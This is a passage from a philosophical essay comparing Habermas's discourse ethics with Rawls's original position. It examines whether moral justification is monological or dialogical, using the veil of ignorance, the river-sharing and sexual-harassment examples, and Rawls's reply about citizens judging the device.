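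Habermas replies, in a digression in the 1983 essay, that Tugendhat has reduced impartiality to a balance of power. Suppose that three partners own a bakery and each can veto any change to its opening hours. One has savings and can wait months for a decision, while the other two need one this week. Despite their equal vetoes, the new hours will probably suit the partner who can wait. Giving people equal chances to press their own interests is no substitute for weighing all those interests impartially. Habermas adds that Tugendhat can no longer distinguish a valid norm from one that is merely in force.

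The bakery example shows that Habermas is right about equal power. But Tugendhat can accept this, because he relies on reasoning to find out which norm is equally good for everyone and uses the vote only to decide who may impose the result. Sánchez Limiñana turns the second charge against Habermas. People who reason for themselves can always find grounds for rejecting a norm in force, whereas a theory that bases validity on consensus seems to leave dissenters with nothing to appeal to. Muguerza adds that even democratic laws coerce people, so individuals must be free to disobey them for reasons of conscience.

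This is unfair to Habermas in one respect. (D) refers to norms that could meet with everyone's approval in a discussion held under the right rules. A dissenter can therefore say that the others interrupted him, or that they never heard from the people who will suffer most. But he is then appealing to a discussion that has not taken place, and must judge for himself how it would have gone.

Tugendhat and Habermas also disagree about where impartiality comes from. Tugendhat points out that people who merely press their interests on one another justify nothing, so the participants must already accept the idea of impartiality when they begin. He objects that Habermas has written impartiality into the rules of the discussion, so the discussion cannot justify it. Habermas answers that he has added nothing, because impartiality belongs to the structure of argument itself. That answer depends on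 deriving (U) from the rules of argument, which even most of his followers do not think he managed to do. On this point, Tugendhat is the more dialogical of the two. He thinks people justify impartiality by showing one another that each of them has an interest in a common practice that admits only norms equally good for everyone. He regards this as an essentially communicative task, because they are explaining why they should want something together.

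Tugendhat returned to the dispute in his *Lectures on Ethics* (1993). He agreed that people should test their moral convictions in discussion, as they test their scientific ones, because others may see a mistake or an aspect they missed. But he called it absurd to require a real discussion with those affected by a moral decision, since they are bound to be partial. If two patients need the last bed in an intensive care unit, a doctor would hardly ask them to argue until one was convinced. Habermas can answer that (U) applies to general norms, and that people can discuss a rule for allocating beds long before they know who will need one. Some partiality would remain, because healthy young taxpayers and people with chronic lung disease already know a good deal about how likely they are to need a bed.

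Courts deal with the same problem by separating the parties, who give evidence and are cross-examined, from the jury, which decides. An impartial panel could decide on moral norms in the same way, after everyone affected had described their interests and others had criticized the descriptions. This would satisfy the second and third steps of Habermas's argument almost completely. But it would not meet his demand that everyone affected be able to convince themselves that the norm is equally good for all. If the panel has heard everything and reasoned well, the conviction of those affected would add little to its knowledge. The best reason for requiring their conviction is Tugendhat's, that the norm will bind them.

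Rubio Carracedo thinks that Habermas underrates the role of acceptance because he wants moral argument to be a form of knowledge. He quotes the Parlement of Rennes, which said in 1758 that the essence of a law is to be accepted, and he sees Rousseau's general will as an attempt to combine acceptance with reason. Habermas could welcome this combination, but he would then have to admit that people need discussion both to reason about norms and to accept them, and that the argument about interests supports only the first need.

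### What discussion adds, according to Rawls

Rawls had discussed the first job himself. In §54 of *A Theory of Justice*, which is about majority rule, he asks why a well-conducted discussion among many people should be more likely to reach the right conclusion than one of them thinking alone. Part of his answer is that, in everyday life, other people's opinions check a person's bias and show him how narrow his view has been. The legislators in Rawls's ideal procedure do not need this help, because a veil of ignorance already keeps them from favouring themselves. They still benefit from discussion, because none of them knows everything the others know or can draw all the conclusions they can draw together.

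Rawls compares this with an argument from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of judging a question correctly. A majority of three voters will then be right about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98 per cent. The voters need not talk to one another, so this is an argument for the private voting that Habermas rejects. Rawls doubts that the argument applies to legislators, because people who discuss a question influence each other's votes. He expects the benefits to come from exchanging information and arguments, and here he is closer to Habermas than he is reputed to be.

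Rawls, however, accepts step 4 only as a practical truth about lawmaking and rejects the idea that agreement is part of what makes a law just. In §54 the legislators are trying to find the law that best fits principles of justice already in place, and discussion only improves their chances of finding it. A gifted legislator with all the facts could find the same law alone, though he would have less reason to trust himself.

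In the original position, discussion loses even its practical benefit, because Rawls stipulates that the parties have the same information and reason equally well. The philosophers who work out what the parties would choose know different things and make different mistakes, so by the reasoning of §54 they should expect to do better together. In 1973, for example, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that Rawls had not shown why the parties would give the basic liberties priority. Rawls could have noticed this gap by himself, but he learned of it from Hart. He accepted the criticism, wrote a new argument and changed the wording of his first principle.

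### Three groups and a river

An example shows how much discussion can change and what that means for Rawls. Three groups live along a river and need a rule for sharing its water. Under Rule 1, they build a dam and divide the stored water equally, which gives each group an income of 6. Under Rule 2, they build nothing and take water in turn, starting with the group nearest the source, which gives them incomes of 10, 9 and 4. Someone who wants the lowest income to be as high as possible chooses Rule 1, because 6 is more than 4. A utilitarian who adds up the incomes chooses Rule 2, because its total is 23 and Rule 1's is 18.

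The third group then tells the others that the lake behind the dam would flood its burial ground. Neither chooser could have learned this from the incomes. The other groups ask whether the graves could be moved. Some of the third group's younger members had thought so, but the elders explain that their duty is to the place itself, and after some argument the younger members agree. The first group had been asking for enough water to irrigate all its land. It now recalls a wood of its own that it would never clear for wheat, and says it needs enough to live on without giving up such places. The second group says much the same. The groups settle on Rule 3, under which a smaller dam leaves the burial ground dry and each group has an income of 5.

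| Rule | Incomes of the three groups | Lowest income | Total income | Burial ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: large dam, equal shares | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 18 | Flooded |
| Rule 2: no dam, upstream groups first | 10, 9, 4 | 4 | 23 | Dry |
| Rule 3: small dam, equal shares | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 15 | Dry |

Every group has a lower income under Rule 3 than under Rule 1. Someone who looks only at incomes would therefore not choose Rule 3, whether they care about the lowest income or the total. But all three groups prefer it after hearing one another.

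A careful surveyor could have learned about the burial ground by asking. The discussion added more than this information when the elders answered the question about moving the graves and when the first group changed its account of what it needed. These are revised need interpretations of the kind Habermas has in mind. A lone planner with very detailed information might have anticipated both, but he would also have had to decide how much income each group ought to give up for the graves, which the groups decided for themselves.

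A follower of Rawls could reasonably object to the example. The original position is meant for choosing principles for basic institutions, not for setting the height of a dam. Lawmakers do that later, when they know their society's circumstances, and in §54 Rawls recommends that they discuss such decisions with one another. Nor would Rawls let them choose a rule by income alone. His first principle protects freedom of conscience and takes priority over the second, so a government may not infringe the third group's religious liberty in order to raise the lowest income from 5 to 6. On this view, Rule 1 was never acceptable, and the chooser who took it applied the difference principle without first applying the principle of liberty.

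This answer works if flooding a burial ground counts as an infringement of religious liberty, but the dam does not forbid anyone to believe or pray. In *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988), the United States Supreme Court considered a plan to build a road through government-owned forest in California that several Native American peoples held sacred. The Court accepted that the project could do devastating harm to their religious practices, but ruled that it did not violate their constitutional right to religious freedom because it did not force them to act against their beliefs. A Rawlsian can reply that the judges took too narrow a view of religious liberty. To show this, he would need to explain what the place means to the people who worship there, which he would probably have to learn from them.

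The river example therefore supports Habermas's view that people need discussion to interpret a liberty and apply it to a case. It does not show that they need discussion to discover that the liberty should exist, since a party who might represent a member of the third group has enough reason to demand it. To extend his argument to the choice of principles, Habermas must show that the parties lack something they need to choose well.

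## Habermas's criticism of the veil of ignorance

In *Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason* (1995), Habermas praises Rawls for reviving Kant's idea of autonomy and explains that he turned "tentative reservations into objections" because the journal had cast him as an adversary. Three of these objections concern the design of the original position. Habermas doubts that self-interested parties can understand citizens who care about justice, that basic rights belong on a list of goods, and that the veil of ignorance guarantees impartial judgment. His doubt about the veil is the most serious, and he says it underlies the other two.

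Rawls answered these objections only briefly. Fernandes de Oliveira (2000) notes in *Critique of Public Reason Revisited* that Rawls restated his procedure in his reply but concentrated on the rest of Habermas's article. Much of the defence therefore has to come from Rawls's other writings and from philosophers sympathetic to him.

### Representatives without a sense of justice

Habermas reads Rawls as dividing the autonomous citizen's capacities between the parties in the original position and the rules they deliberate under. Citizens have a conception of the good and also a sense of justice, which lets them keep to fair terms even to their own disadvantage. The parties have only what they need to pursue a conception of the good. The rules supply the citizen's moral side by making all parties equal and preventing each from knowing whom he represents. Rawls adopted this division when he still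 hoped to present the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice, and he kept it after giving up that hope.

The parties must still look after their clients' interest in acting justly. A landowner's daughter, for example, might be ashamed to live off the labour of serfs. Her representative wants the best terms for her, and her shame matters to him only as a fact about her. Habermas allows that a trustee can advance aims that he does not know in detail. But he doubts that considerations of justice keep their meaning when the parties, whom he too calls "rational egoists", deal with them.

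Rawlsians answer that the constraints on the parties, not the parties' motives, represent what is reasonable. When one child cuts a cake and another chooses the first slice, the cutter makes the slices equal out of greed. The cutter need not care about fairness, because whoever made the rule did. Similarly, the daughter's representative cannot tell whether he represents her or a serf, so he rejects serfdom without sharing her shame. In *John Rawls: His Life and Theory of Justice*, Pogge also distinguishes the citizens' role from that of their representatives. Citizens are to design their society's rules by a standard that "purely prudential representatives" would agree on, and they show their sense of justice by deciding to use that standard.

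The parties are also less ignorant than Habermas's description suggests. Rawls stipulates that they know people will have to live by whatever they agree on, so they must avoid principles that some people could not bear to keep after learning their place in society. Habermas accepts such additions but thinks they undermine the design, because the parties begin to resemble moral persons. This does not follow, because the parties can take account of moral commitments without sharing them. An atheist lawyer can know that his client will not work on the Sabbath, and negotiate her contract accordingly, without adopting her faith. Habermas concedes that the point may matter little for the rest of Rawls's project.

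The cake example leaves open why anyone should accept the rule. Bird-Pollan (2009), in *Rawls: Construction and Justification*, argues that Rawls relies on Kant's view that rationality requires reciprocity without attempting Kant's proof that we are rational and so committed to respecting one another. The constraints therefore rest on convictions that Rawls expects his readers to share. If one of those convictions is mistaken, the parties cannot correct it.

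### Rights on a list of goods

A self-interested chooser can value a right only as something good to have. Habermas thinks this is why Rawls has to put liberties on the list of primary goods, next to income and wealth. He objects that treating liberties as goods confuses norms with values.

The norm that surgeons need their patients' consent differs from the value of good health in four ways. The norm tells surgeons what they must do, whereas health is something people try to achieve. A surgeon either complies with the norm or breaks it, but a patient can be more or less healthy. The norm binds all surgeons equally, while different groups rank health differently against piety or pleasure. Finally, valid norms must be consistent with one another, whereas values constantly compete. If consent were just one good among others, a surgeon could weigh it against the ten years of life that an unwanted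 operation would add.

Habermas concludes that rights are relations between people, not things they can possess, and that people have equal rights only if they recognize one another as free and equal. He finds support in Rawls's own demand that the political liberties have a "fair value", meaning that citizens with similar abilities and motivation should have roughly equal chances of holding office and influencing elections, whether they are rich or poor. A cleaner and a newspaper owner may have the same right to stand for parliament but very different prospects. Habermas claims that this difference between having a right and being able to use it has no equivalent for goods, since possessing a good can't be separated from enjoying it.

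He is wrong about that. In his lecture "Equality of What?" (1979), the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a disabled person may be able to do much less than others with the same income. Equal shares of a good, like equal rights, can therefore be worth very different amounts to different people.

Rawls answers the main charge with the priority of liberty, which keeps a government from sacrificing some citizens' rights for a greater benefit to others. Habermas asks why the parties would adopt this priority, since a self-interested person might well give up a little liberty for a lot of money. Hart had found a similar gap in Rawls's argument, and Rawls filled it by redefining primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, including what they need to develop their moral capacities. Habermas replies that if the list needs this correction, Rawls should reconsider the design that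 made him start with a list of goods.

Habermas is right that the priority of liberty does not follow from prudence alone and depends largely on Rawls's idea of the citizen. But the parties' comparison of rights as goods does not make citizens' rights any weaker, because a majority cannot trade those rights away once the first principle is in force. The objection therefore damages Rawls's account of how the parties reach the principle more than the principle itself.

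### Withholding information and widening perspectives

Habermas approaches the veil through the Golden Rule. "Do not do to others what you would not have them do to you" makes one person's preferences the test, so a man who enjoys blunt criticism may criticize others bluntly. Kant's test is better because a rule passes only if everyone could will it. But someone who applies this test alone still judges from his own point of view, and his judgment would hold for others only if they all saw the world as he does. Habermas thinks people in modern societies cannot assume this.

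Rawls gives the parties a common point of view from the beginning by removing the information that distinguishes them. Habermas wants participants in a practical discourse to keep what they know and widen their perspectives. Each has to enter into the way all the others understand themselves and the world, until they can judge a norm from what he calls a "we-perspective". Along the way, they also criticize the language in which they interpret their needs. The interests they can all share then emerge "step by step". Habermas's participants also leave things out, but they decide for themselves what to leave out after hearing one another.

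University examinations illustrate what monological and dialogical justification can each do. An examiner who marks scripts without names cannot favour his friends or punish a student who complained about him. Anonymity works because everyone agrees that a candidate's name has nothing to do with the quality of her answer. But suppose one candidate is dyslexic and loses marks for spelling in a history paper. The examiner treats her like everyone else and never learns that his marking scheme partly measures the wrong thing, which he might have learned by talking to her.

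Rawlsians can begin their defence of the veil by arguing that ignorance removes bargaining advantages, including the power to make threats. Habermas can reply that discourse also excludes threats. But people can be biased without making threats or being insincere. A landlord may listen to his tenants with real sympathy and still honestly find the arguments against rent control more convincing than they are. Behind the veil, he would not know that he was a landlord. Habermas's rules offer no equally direct protection against this bias, though the tenants can try to point it out.

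### What the designer has to know

Habermas argues that by starting with ignorance, Rawls takes on a "double burden of proof". The veil must cover every viewpoint and interest that could distort the parties' judgment, but it may cover only matters that can immediately be ruled out as candidates for a common good acceptable to free and equal citizens. Similarly, anonymous exam marking should hide students' names, which could bias the examiner, but not a medical note about dyslexia, which the examiner needs to mark fairly.

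The second requirement is harder to meet because Rawls lifts the veil in stages. After the parties choose the principles, delegates who know their society's general circumstances write a constitution. Legislators then pass laws, and finally judges and officials apply them with full knowledge of the cases. At each later stage, people have to respect the principles already chosen. Anything judges learn that counts against the principles comes too late to affect the parties' choice. To avoid what Habermas calls "unpleasant surprises", the designer of the original position has to anticipate at least some of the information he keeps from the parties.

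The argument has four steps:

1. The veil guarantees impartial judgment only if it hides nothing that is relevant to justice.
2. To be sure of this, the designer must know what is relevant before the parties choose.
3. Citizens sometimes discover what is relevant only through later experience and by learning from one another.
4. Therefore the designer cannot guarantee in advance that judgments behind the veil will be impartial.

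Habermas adds that the guarantee would hold only if Rawls's basic concepts, such as fair cooperation and the politically autonomous citizen, never needed revision, whatever people learn in the future. This standard is demanding, and Rawls could settle for less than a guarantee. But the argument is still a useful warning to anyone who designs such a procedure.

Habermas's criticism is weak where it suggests that the veil itself keeps out the relevant information. The veil hides facts about particular people but leaves the parties their general knowledge. A party does not know whether his client is dyslexic, but he may know that some people are and how it affects them. The parties could therefore know much of what citizens learn from one another, in a general form, if somebody had discovered it and thought to include it.

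### Sexual harassment and the family

In 1974, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after the strain of a professor's repeated sexual advances had made her ill. She applied for unemployment insurance, but the authorities refused her claim because they decided she had left for personal reasons. Wood then turned to a group of women at the university, including an instructor named Lin Farley, who discovered that they had all had similar experiences. They called the problem "sexual harassment", and in May 1975 they held a public meeting at which women testified about it. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the United States Supreme Court accepted that sexual harassment could be unlawful sex discrimination. The new term allowed people to name as an injustice behaviour that they had often treated as flirtation or private misfortune.

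Suppose a male philosopher in 1970 had used the original position to judge workplace rules. The veil would have allowed him to condemn sexual harassment, since a party who might represent a woman has a strong reason to forbid it, and reasoning as though he did not know his sex would have made it harder for him to excuse it. But he could give the parties only the general facts he knew, and many women who were harassed thought of it as their own bad luck. He would probably have overlooked the problem until they testified about it. The case therefore supports the third step of Habermas's argument, but the gap was in the philosopher's general knowledge. After 1975, he could have filled that gap and completed the reasoning alone.

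Wood's case is also awkward for Habermas, because the women first met among themselves, not with everyone affected. In "Rethinking the Public Sphere" (1990), the philosopher Nancy Fraser lists "sexual harassment" among the terms that feminists developed in separate publics and then brought into wider debate. A rule that anyone may voice her needs is of limited use to a woman who does not yet have words for them, especially if her employer is present. Habermas can count the women's meetings as part of a longer discourse, since they were revising the language they used to describe their needs. But he then has to admit that people sometimes learn more at first by excluding others.

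Rawls's treatment of the family is a better example of a mistake in the design of the original position. To make the parties care about later generations, he suggested in *A Theory of Justice* that they could be heads of families. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin objected in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that this assumption hides conflicts within the household. A husband who speaks for his family has no particular reason to ask whether his wife does an unfair share of the housework. Rawls had included the family in the basic structure but had said little about justice inside it, and he had let the head of the family speak for the other members before considering what they might say.

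Rawls was slow to correct this in print. In a July 1998 letter to his editor, printed in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005), he called feminism "a topic I never wrote about before", though he often lectured on it. "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited", in the same volume, holds that principles of justice constrain the family even though they do not directly regulate its internal life, so a husband may not use the privacy of the home to deny his wife's basic rights. Okin kept the original position and used it to correct Rawls's design, because she thought that parties who really did not know their sex would reject the arrangements she criticized.

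Fernandes de Oliveira complains that both philosophers become evasive when critics ask about the "concrete other", a particular person whose life crosses the line between public and private. The complaint fits the early Rawls well, but Habermas's commitment to dialogue did not keep him from overlooking the same people. Fraser made a similar complaint about him in 1985, when she argued that his social theory neglected gender and women's unpaid work.

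### McCarthy and Baynes

Thomas McCarthy's 1994 article "Kantian Constructivism and Reconstructivism" names Rawls's and Habermas's methods in its title. A constructivist builds a procedure from ideas about persons and society and uses it to reach principles. A reconstructivist tries to state the rules that people already rely on when they argue. Gledhill, who uses the same terms, explains that Habermas means only to uncover a form of reason that people already use in discussion. If he succeeds, he doesn't have to justify the design of his procedure, because he has discovered it rather than designed it.

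Habermas therefore tells Rawls to describe the moral point of view "in a strictly procedural manner", without substantive ideas of the citizen or of fair cooperation. Rawls answers that procedures always depend on such ideas, and Gledhill agrees that Habermas relies on the value of autonomy. But Gledhill thinks Rawls's reply misses an important difference. Participants can question the assumptions behind a discussion during the discussion itself, while Rawls's parties cannot object to the veil. For example, if a chairman keeps interrupting the women, one of them can object, and the others can change how they conduct the meeting.

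McCarthy also doubted that widening perspectives would bring people as close to agreement as Habermas hoped. In *Ideals and Illusions* (1991), he argued that people interpret their needs through different values, and that argument may not remove these differences. A Catholic nurse and a patient who wants help to die may each explain the other's view accurately and still disagree about what the law should allow. Their mutual understanding is valuable, but it does not give them the common judgment that (U) requires.

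Kenneth Baynes supports Habermas in *The Normative Grounds of Social Criticism* (1992) but rejects part of the usual case against Rawls. Harry van der Linden, in his *Review of Kenneth Baynes, The Normative Grounds of Social Criticism*, reports Baynes's thesis that Kant, Rawls and Habermas all base social criticism on agreement among free and equal persons, and that each develops the idea better than his predecessor. David Estlund (1992), in his review of the book, credits Baynes with showing that Rawls does not derive justice from a morally neutral idea of rational choice. If Baynes is right, the complaint about self-interested parties is much weaker. Baynes still criticizes Rawls for reasoning monologically and for neglecting the institutions that serious public debate needs.

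Estlund does not assess the second criticism, though he agrees with Baynes that Rawls's theory tends towards deliberative democracy, in which public convictions confer legitimacy only if citizens have suitable ways to deliberate. He thinks the first criticism applies at least as well to Habermas. He separates describing the moral point of view from choosing principles. Habermas describes the moral point of view without asking what people in any particular society believe, whereas Rawls checks the design of the original position against ideas in the culture of modern democracies. Estlund concludes that Habermas is the more monological of the two in how he describes the moral point of view. Habermas could answer that his test of self-contradiction supports the rules against exclusion and coercion whatever a particular society believes. This is a fair defence of those rules, but not of (U).

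### A thinner veil

If the veil hides too much, Rawls could make it thinner. He considered this in his 1980 lectures, "Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory". A thin veil starts from full information and removes only enough to prevent bias, whereas a thick veil starts from no information and adds only enough for a rational choice. Rawls preferred the thick one. Behind a thin veil, the parties could know how many citizens belonged to each religion, what work they did and what they complained about, as long as no party knew whom he represented.

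Knowing how many citizens belong to each religion could lead a party to favor the majority's religion. Suppose that nine-tenths of citizens belong to one church. If the government gives that church privileges, its members value their lives at 10 and everyone else values theirs at 0. If all religions have equal freedom, everyone values their life at 8. A party who knows the proportions but not his own religion, and who calculates the odds, expects 9 from the privileges (0.9 × 10) and 8 from equal freedom, so he chooses the privileges. Behind the thick veil, he does not know the proportions and cannot make this calculation. A cautious party would choose equal freedom even if he knew them, but the minority's protection would then depend on his caution.

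A designer could avoid this problem by giving the parties the testimony but not the numbers. The parties would learn that some people have graves by the river and that some women leave their jobs because of a superior's advances, but not how many. This would answer much of Habermas's criticism and require little change to Rawls's theory, which already allows the parties general knowledge.

Thinning the veil would not help with testimony that nobody has yet given. In 1970, even a party behind the thinnest veil would have read nothing about "sexual harassment", because the term was not yet in use. The parties would also have to accept the testimony in whatever words the designer gave them. If the designer wrote in Wood's file that she had left her job for personal reasons, they would all read the same phrase and could not ask her whether it was true.

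## Rawls's reply that citizens themselves use and judge the original position

The parties in the original position know only what its designer tells them, so it matters a great deal who the designer is and what entitles him to decide. Habermas raised this question in 1983, when he accused Rawls of presenting principles of justice as an expert's findings. Rawls answered in 1995 that citizens themselves use the original position, criticize its design and decide whether to accept the principles it leads to.

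### The charge of expertise

Habermas bases the charge on his claim that anyone can carry out Rawls's procedure alone. In the passage Rubio Carracedo quotes, Habermas adds that this holds for the moral philosopher too. A philosopher who can justify basic norms by himself has no need to consult the people who will live under them, and can publish his conclusions as a theory. Habermas thinks Rawls did this when he should have contributed, as one participant among others, to a debate about the institutions of late capitalist society.

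The charge is more about the status Rawls gives his conclusions than about his reasoning. When a retired judge argues for a wealth tax in a newspaper, her readers can accept or reject her argument. But if the government then appoints her to set the rate, the same argument becomes the basis for a ruling they must obey.

One passage in *A Theory of Justice* gives Habermas some support. In §9, Rawls tells the reader that, for the purposes of the book, only the reader's views and the author's count, and that other people's opinions serve only to clear their heads. Rawls gives the reader an equal say here, which an expert would hardly do, but an author and a reader comparing their convictions is still very different from a public debate.

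Habermas also made a seemingly opposite complaint, quoted by Gledhill, that Rawls is "speaking as a citizen of the United States" once he tries to derive substantive principles. For this reason Habermas regards *A Theory of Justice* as only partly a work of philosophy. The two complaints are compatible if Rawls speaks as a citizen while claiming a philosopher's authority. Habermas tries to keep the two roles apart in his own work. According to Verovšek's *Jürgen Habermas and the public intellectual in modern democratic life* (2022), Habermas holds that a philosopher who enters public debate is one citizen among many. Habermas likewise ends his 1995 article by allowing philosophers to join the debate as intellectuals but not as experts.

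Rawls can therefore answer the charge by showing that he never claimed the extra authority, which he does by explaining what the original position is for and who judges it.

### Three standpoints

In the 1985 article *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls proposes to "apply the principle of toleration to philosophy itself". A tolerant state does not take sides between churches. Similarly, Rawls wants the public conception of justice to depend as little as possible on disputed philosophical or religious doctrines. The original position fits this aim if it is only a device of representation that citizens use to model convictions they already have. A citizen who believes that sex should not affect political rights expresses this by keeping the parties ignorant of the sex of the people they represent. She can then work out which principles the parties would choose and ask whether she still believes everything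 she put into the model.

A citizen using the original position need not suppose that anyone ever met behind a veil of ignorance, or that people are really selves without families or faiths. Rawls compares her to an actor playing Macbeth, who does not have to think he is a king fighting for his throne. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Finlayson's book on the debate similarly describes the original position as an organizational device that lays out the premises of Rawls's argument clearly.

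Rawls distinguishes three standpoints in *Political Liberalism* and returns to them in his reply. The first is that of the parties in the original position. The second is that of citizens in a well-ordered society, an imagined society whose institutions satisfy the principles of justice and whose members all accept those principles and know that the others do. The third is that of "you and me", the real people considering whether justice as fairness is a good theory.

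| Standpoint | Who occupies it | What they do there | Could one person complete the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties in the original position | Imagined representatives | Choose principles behind the veil of ignorance | Yes |
| Citizens of a well-ordered society | Imagined citizens who accept the principles | Live under the principles and, if the theory is right, come to support them | Yes, because a theorist can work out how they would respond |
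| You and me | Real people | Judge the device, the principles and the picture of the well-ordered society | Each person can reach a judgment, but nobody can reach everyone's |

The parties have no say over the veil, and the imagined citizens accept the principles because Rawls describes them that way. Only people at the third standpoint can find fault with the theory. In his 1995 article, Habermas distinguishes the fictional citizens inside Rawls's theory from real citizens, and insists that a theorist must submit the whole theory to the real ones without settling their verdict in advance. Rawls can fairly reply that the third standpoint already gives real citizens this role.

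### A discussion without experts

Rawls calls the discussion at the third standpoint an omnilogue. All citizens take part in it over time, individually and in associations, and philosophers have no special authority. They may know more than other people about some subjects, but so may anyone else. Rawls counts his own book as one of the contributions and expects it to stay in the discussion only as long as people pay attention to it.

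Rawls places few restrictions on what people may say in this discussion. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) asks judges, government officials and candidates for office to use public reason, which means defending their positions on fundamental questions with reasons that other free and equal citizens might reasonably accept. This requirement does not apply in the background culture, his name for the churches, universities, clubs and other associations of civil society. There, a bishop may preach against the original position because its parties do not know their clients' faith, and a Marxist may attack it for giving too little weight to who owns the factories. Neither has to translate the objection into neutral terms. Rawls adds that some people who seem to reject public reason really want full and open discussion in the background culture, which he also supports.

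An open discussion can still be very unequal. Habermas's rules for a practical discourse require that everyone affected can speak without pressure, whereas Rawls relies mainly on the legal protection of free speech and admits that citizens may argue badly. In the 1997 essay, Rawls does call for public financing of elections and public occasions for serious debate, because organized interests distort discussion with their campaign contributions. These measures would help a poor candidate but do little for a cleaner who has never heard of the original position and whom no philosopher is likely to ask about it. Rawls's denial that there are experts in the omnilogue therefore addresses who has authority, but not whom people actually listen to.

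The American philosopher Anthony Laden supports Rawls on authority. In "The House That Jack Built" (2003), he reads Rawls's arguments as public justifications addressed to fellow citizens, rather than as deductions from human nature or rationality. In *Reasoning: A Social Picture* (2012), he argues more generally that to reason with people is to invite them to take one's words as speaking for them too, and that they are free to decline. A citizen who objects that Rawls's description of free and equal persons leaves her out gives him a reason to think again, because he claimed to be describing convictions that she shares. A patient who rejects a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, without knowing how to read one, gives the radiologist no such reason.

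Michael Dusche defends Rawls differently in *Experts or mediators?* (2002), adapting an argument by the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine argued that linguists translating an unknown language could write conflicting manuals that all fitted everything the speakers said and did. Similarly, several theories of justice might fit citizens' convictions equally well. A philosopher could not then declare one of them correct, but could still help citizens understand one another. Albersmeier, in *Popularizing Moral Philosophy by Acting as a Moral Expert*, cites Dusche for this picture of the philosopher as a skilled moderator.

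The comparison with Quine does not quite rule out expertise, since physicists may have two theories that fit the data equally well and still know far more about physics than anyone else. The evidence in Rawls's case does count against expertise, because much of it consists of citizens' own considered convictions, and each citizen knows his own at least as well as a philosopher does.

### How citizens test the result

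Rawls's main claim, which he calls a conjecture, is that the principles the parties choose will turn out to be the most reasonable ones for a democracy of free and equal citizens. Citizens check the conjecture by adjusting their principles and considered judgments until the two fit together, a state Rawls calls reflective equilibrium. Suppose a surgeon believes that talented people deserve whatever they can earn. She finds the veil of ignorance fair but sees that it leads to the difference principle, which conflicts with her belief. She may decide that nobody deserves the talents they were born with and give up the belief, or she may keep it and conclude that something is wrong with the veil.

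Rawls calls a person's reflective equilibrium wide when she has considered the main rival conceptions of justice and the arguments for them, which she could do alone by reading. In his reply to Habermas, he says the equilibrium must also be general, meaning that all citizens affirm the same political conception, and that each of them must have taken account of the others' arguments. Rawls regards this as an ideal that people can approach but never reach.

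No one can reach a general reflective equilibrium alone, because it consists partly in what other people think. Rubio Carracedo argued in 1989 that Rawls's constant appeal to reflective equilibrium implies deliberation. That overstates the case for the equilibrium of *A Theory of Justice*, which involves only the reader and the author, but the claim fits Rawls's 1995 reply. Rubio Carracedo finds this change under way in Rawls's 1980 lectures, which treat moral objectivity as a matter of constructing a social point of view that all can accept. Rawls therefore had much of his answer three years before Habermas made the charge.

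Even a general equilibrium falls short of what Habermas wants. If citizens hear one another's arguments and each then concludes that the same principles are right, their separate judgments agree, but this is dialogical only in McMahon's weak sense. An overlapping consensus also lets citizens hold the same principles for different reasons, whereas Habermas wants the same reasons to convince everyone.

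### Whether Habermas has a comprehensive doctrine

Rawls opens his reply by arguing that Habermas's theory is more philosophically ambitious than his own. The first of the two main differences he sees between them is that his theory is limited to politics, while Habermas's is a comprehensive doctrine. Kędziora quotes Rawls as saying that Habermas wants "to give a general account of meaning, reference, and truth or validity". Philosophers disagree about all of these subjects, and Rawls wants citizens to be able to agree on justice without settling them first.

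A Catholic judge may believe that murder would be wrong even if everyone agreed to permit it. She can still fully support equal liberty and independent courts. But she cannot accept that agreement in discourse helps to make a moral norm valid, because she believes God's law does that. A government that justified its constitution by appealing to discourse ethics would be taking sides against her faith, even though she is a good democratic citizen.

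The charge is mild, because Rawls does not consider a doctrine false or unreasonable merely for being comprehensive. In 1997 he accepted Habermas's discourse conception of legitimacy as a possible basis for public reason, along with Catholic views of the common good when people express them as political values. Rawls also concedes that his first book presented justice as fairness as a comprehensive liberal doctrine that all members of its well-ordered society would share. The contrast with Habermas therefore holds only for the Rawls of *Political Liberalism*, and it does not help Rawls defend the earlier book, which Habermas criticized in 1983.

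Rawls also uses more than one standard for what counts as comprehensive. In *Political Liberalism* he mainly means doctrines about what is valuable in life, including ideals of character, friendship and the family. Discourse ethics hardly fits this description, since Habermas leaves people to decide for themselves how to live. Kędziora points out that in his reply to Habermas, Rawls judges comprehensiveness by whether a theory enters philosophical controversies. Habermas's theory certainly does, but it is unclear whether Rawls's stays out of them.

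Habermas replied in 1995 and again in 1996 that Rawls cannot stay out of philosophical disputes. To explain why principles of justice should claim to be reasonable rather than true, Rawls has to say what "reasonable" and "true" mean and how they are related, and any answer will be disputed. Kędziora agrees that the questions Rawls tried to avoid keep coming back. Habermas also considers his own approach more modest than Rawls's, because he confines philosophy to explaining procedures and leaves the choice of principles to citizens.

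Rawls tells citizens which principles he thinks they should adopt but tries not to tell them what truth is, while Habermas offers an account of truth but tries to leave the choice of principles to citizens. Rainer Forst, a German philosopher who studied with Habermas, argues in a 2017 article that readers should interpret Rawls's theory of morality and politics as Kantian but not comprehensive. If that is possible, Habermas might defend the political part of his theory in the same way. That would be harder for discourse ethics, which covers promises between friends as well as constitutions. In "Reply to My Critics" (2011), Habermas still follows Kant in treating practical reason as a guide to both individual actions and the design of a legitimate constitution.

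This bears on the charge of expertise, though not on whether one person can complete the reasoning in the original position, because Habermas makes a strong claim about what other people have already accepted. He tells someone who denies the rules of discourse that she contradicts herself whenever she argues in earnest. Rawls only asks whether she finds the restrictions on the parties fair. Habermas can answer that anyone may look for the contradiction herself, and that he treats his account of the rules as fallible. By this standard neither speaks as an expert, though a citizen will probably find it easier to say what she considers fair than what she presupposes when she argues.

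### Reasoning inside the device and arguing about it

Rawls's reply gives his theory two levels. At the inner level, a person accepts the restrictions of the original position and works out what the parties would choose. At the outer level, citizens argue about whether the restrictions are right and whether they can accept the resulting principles.

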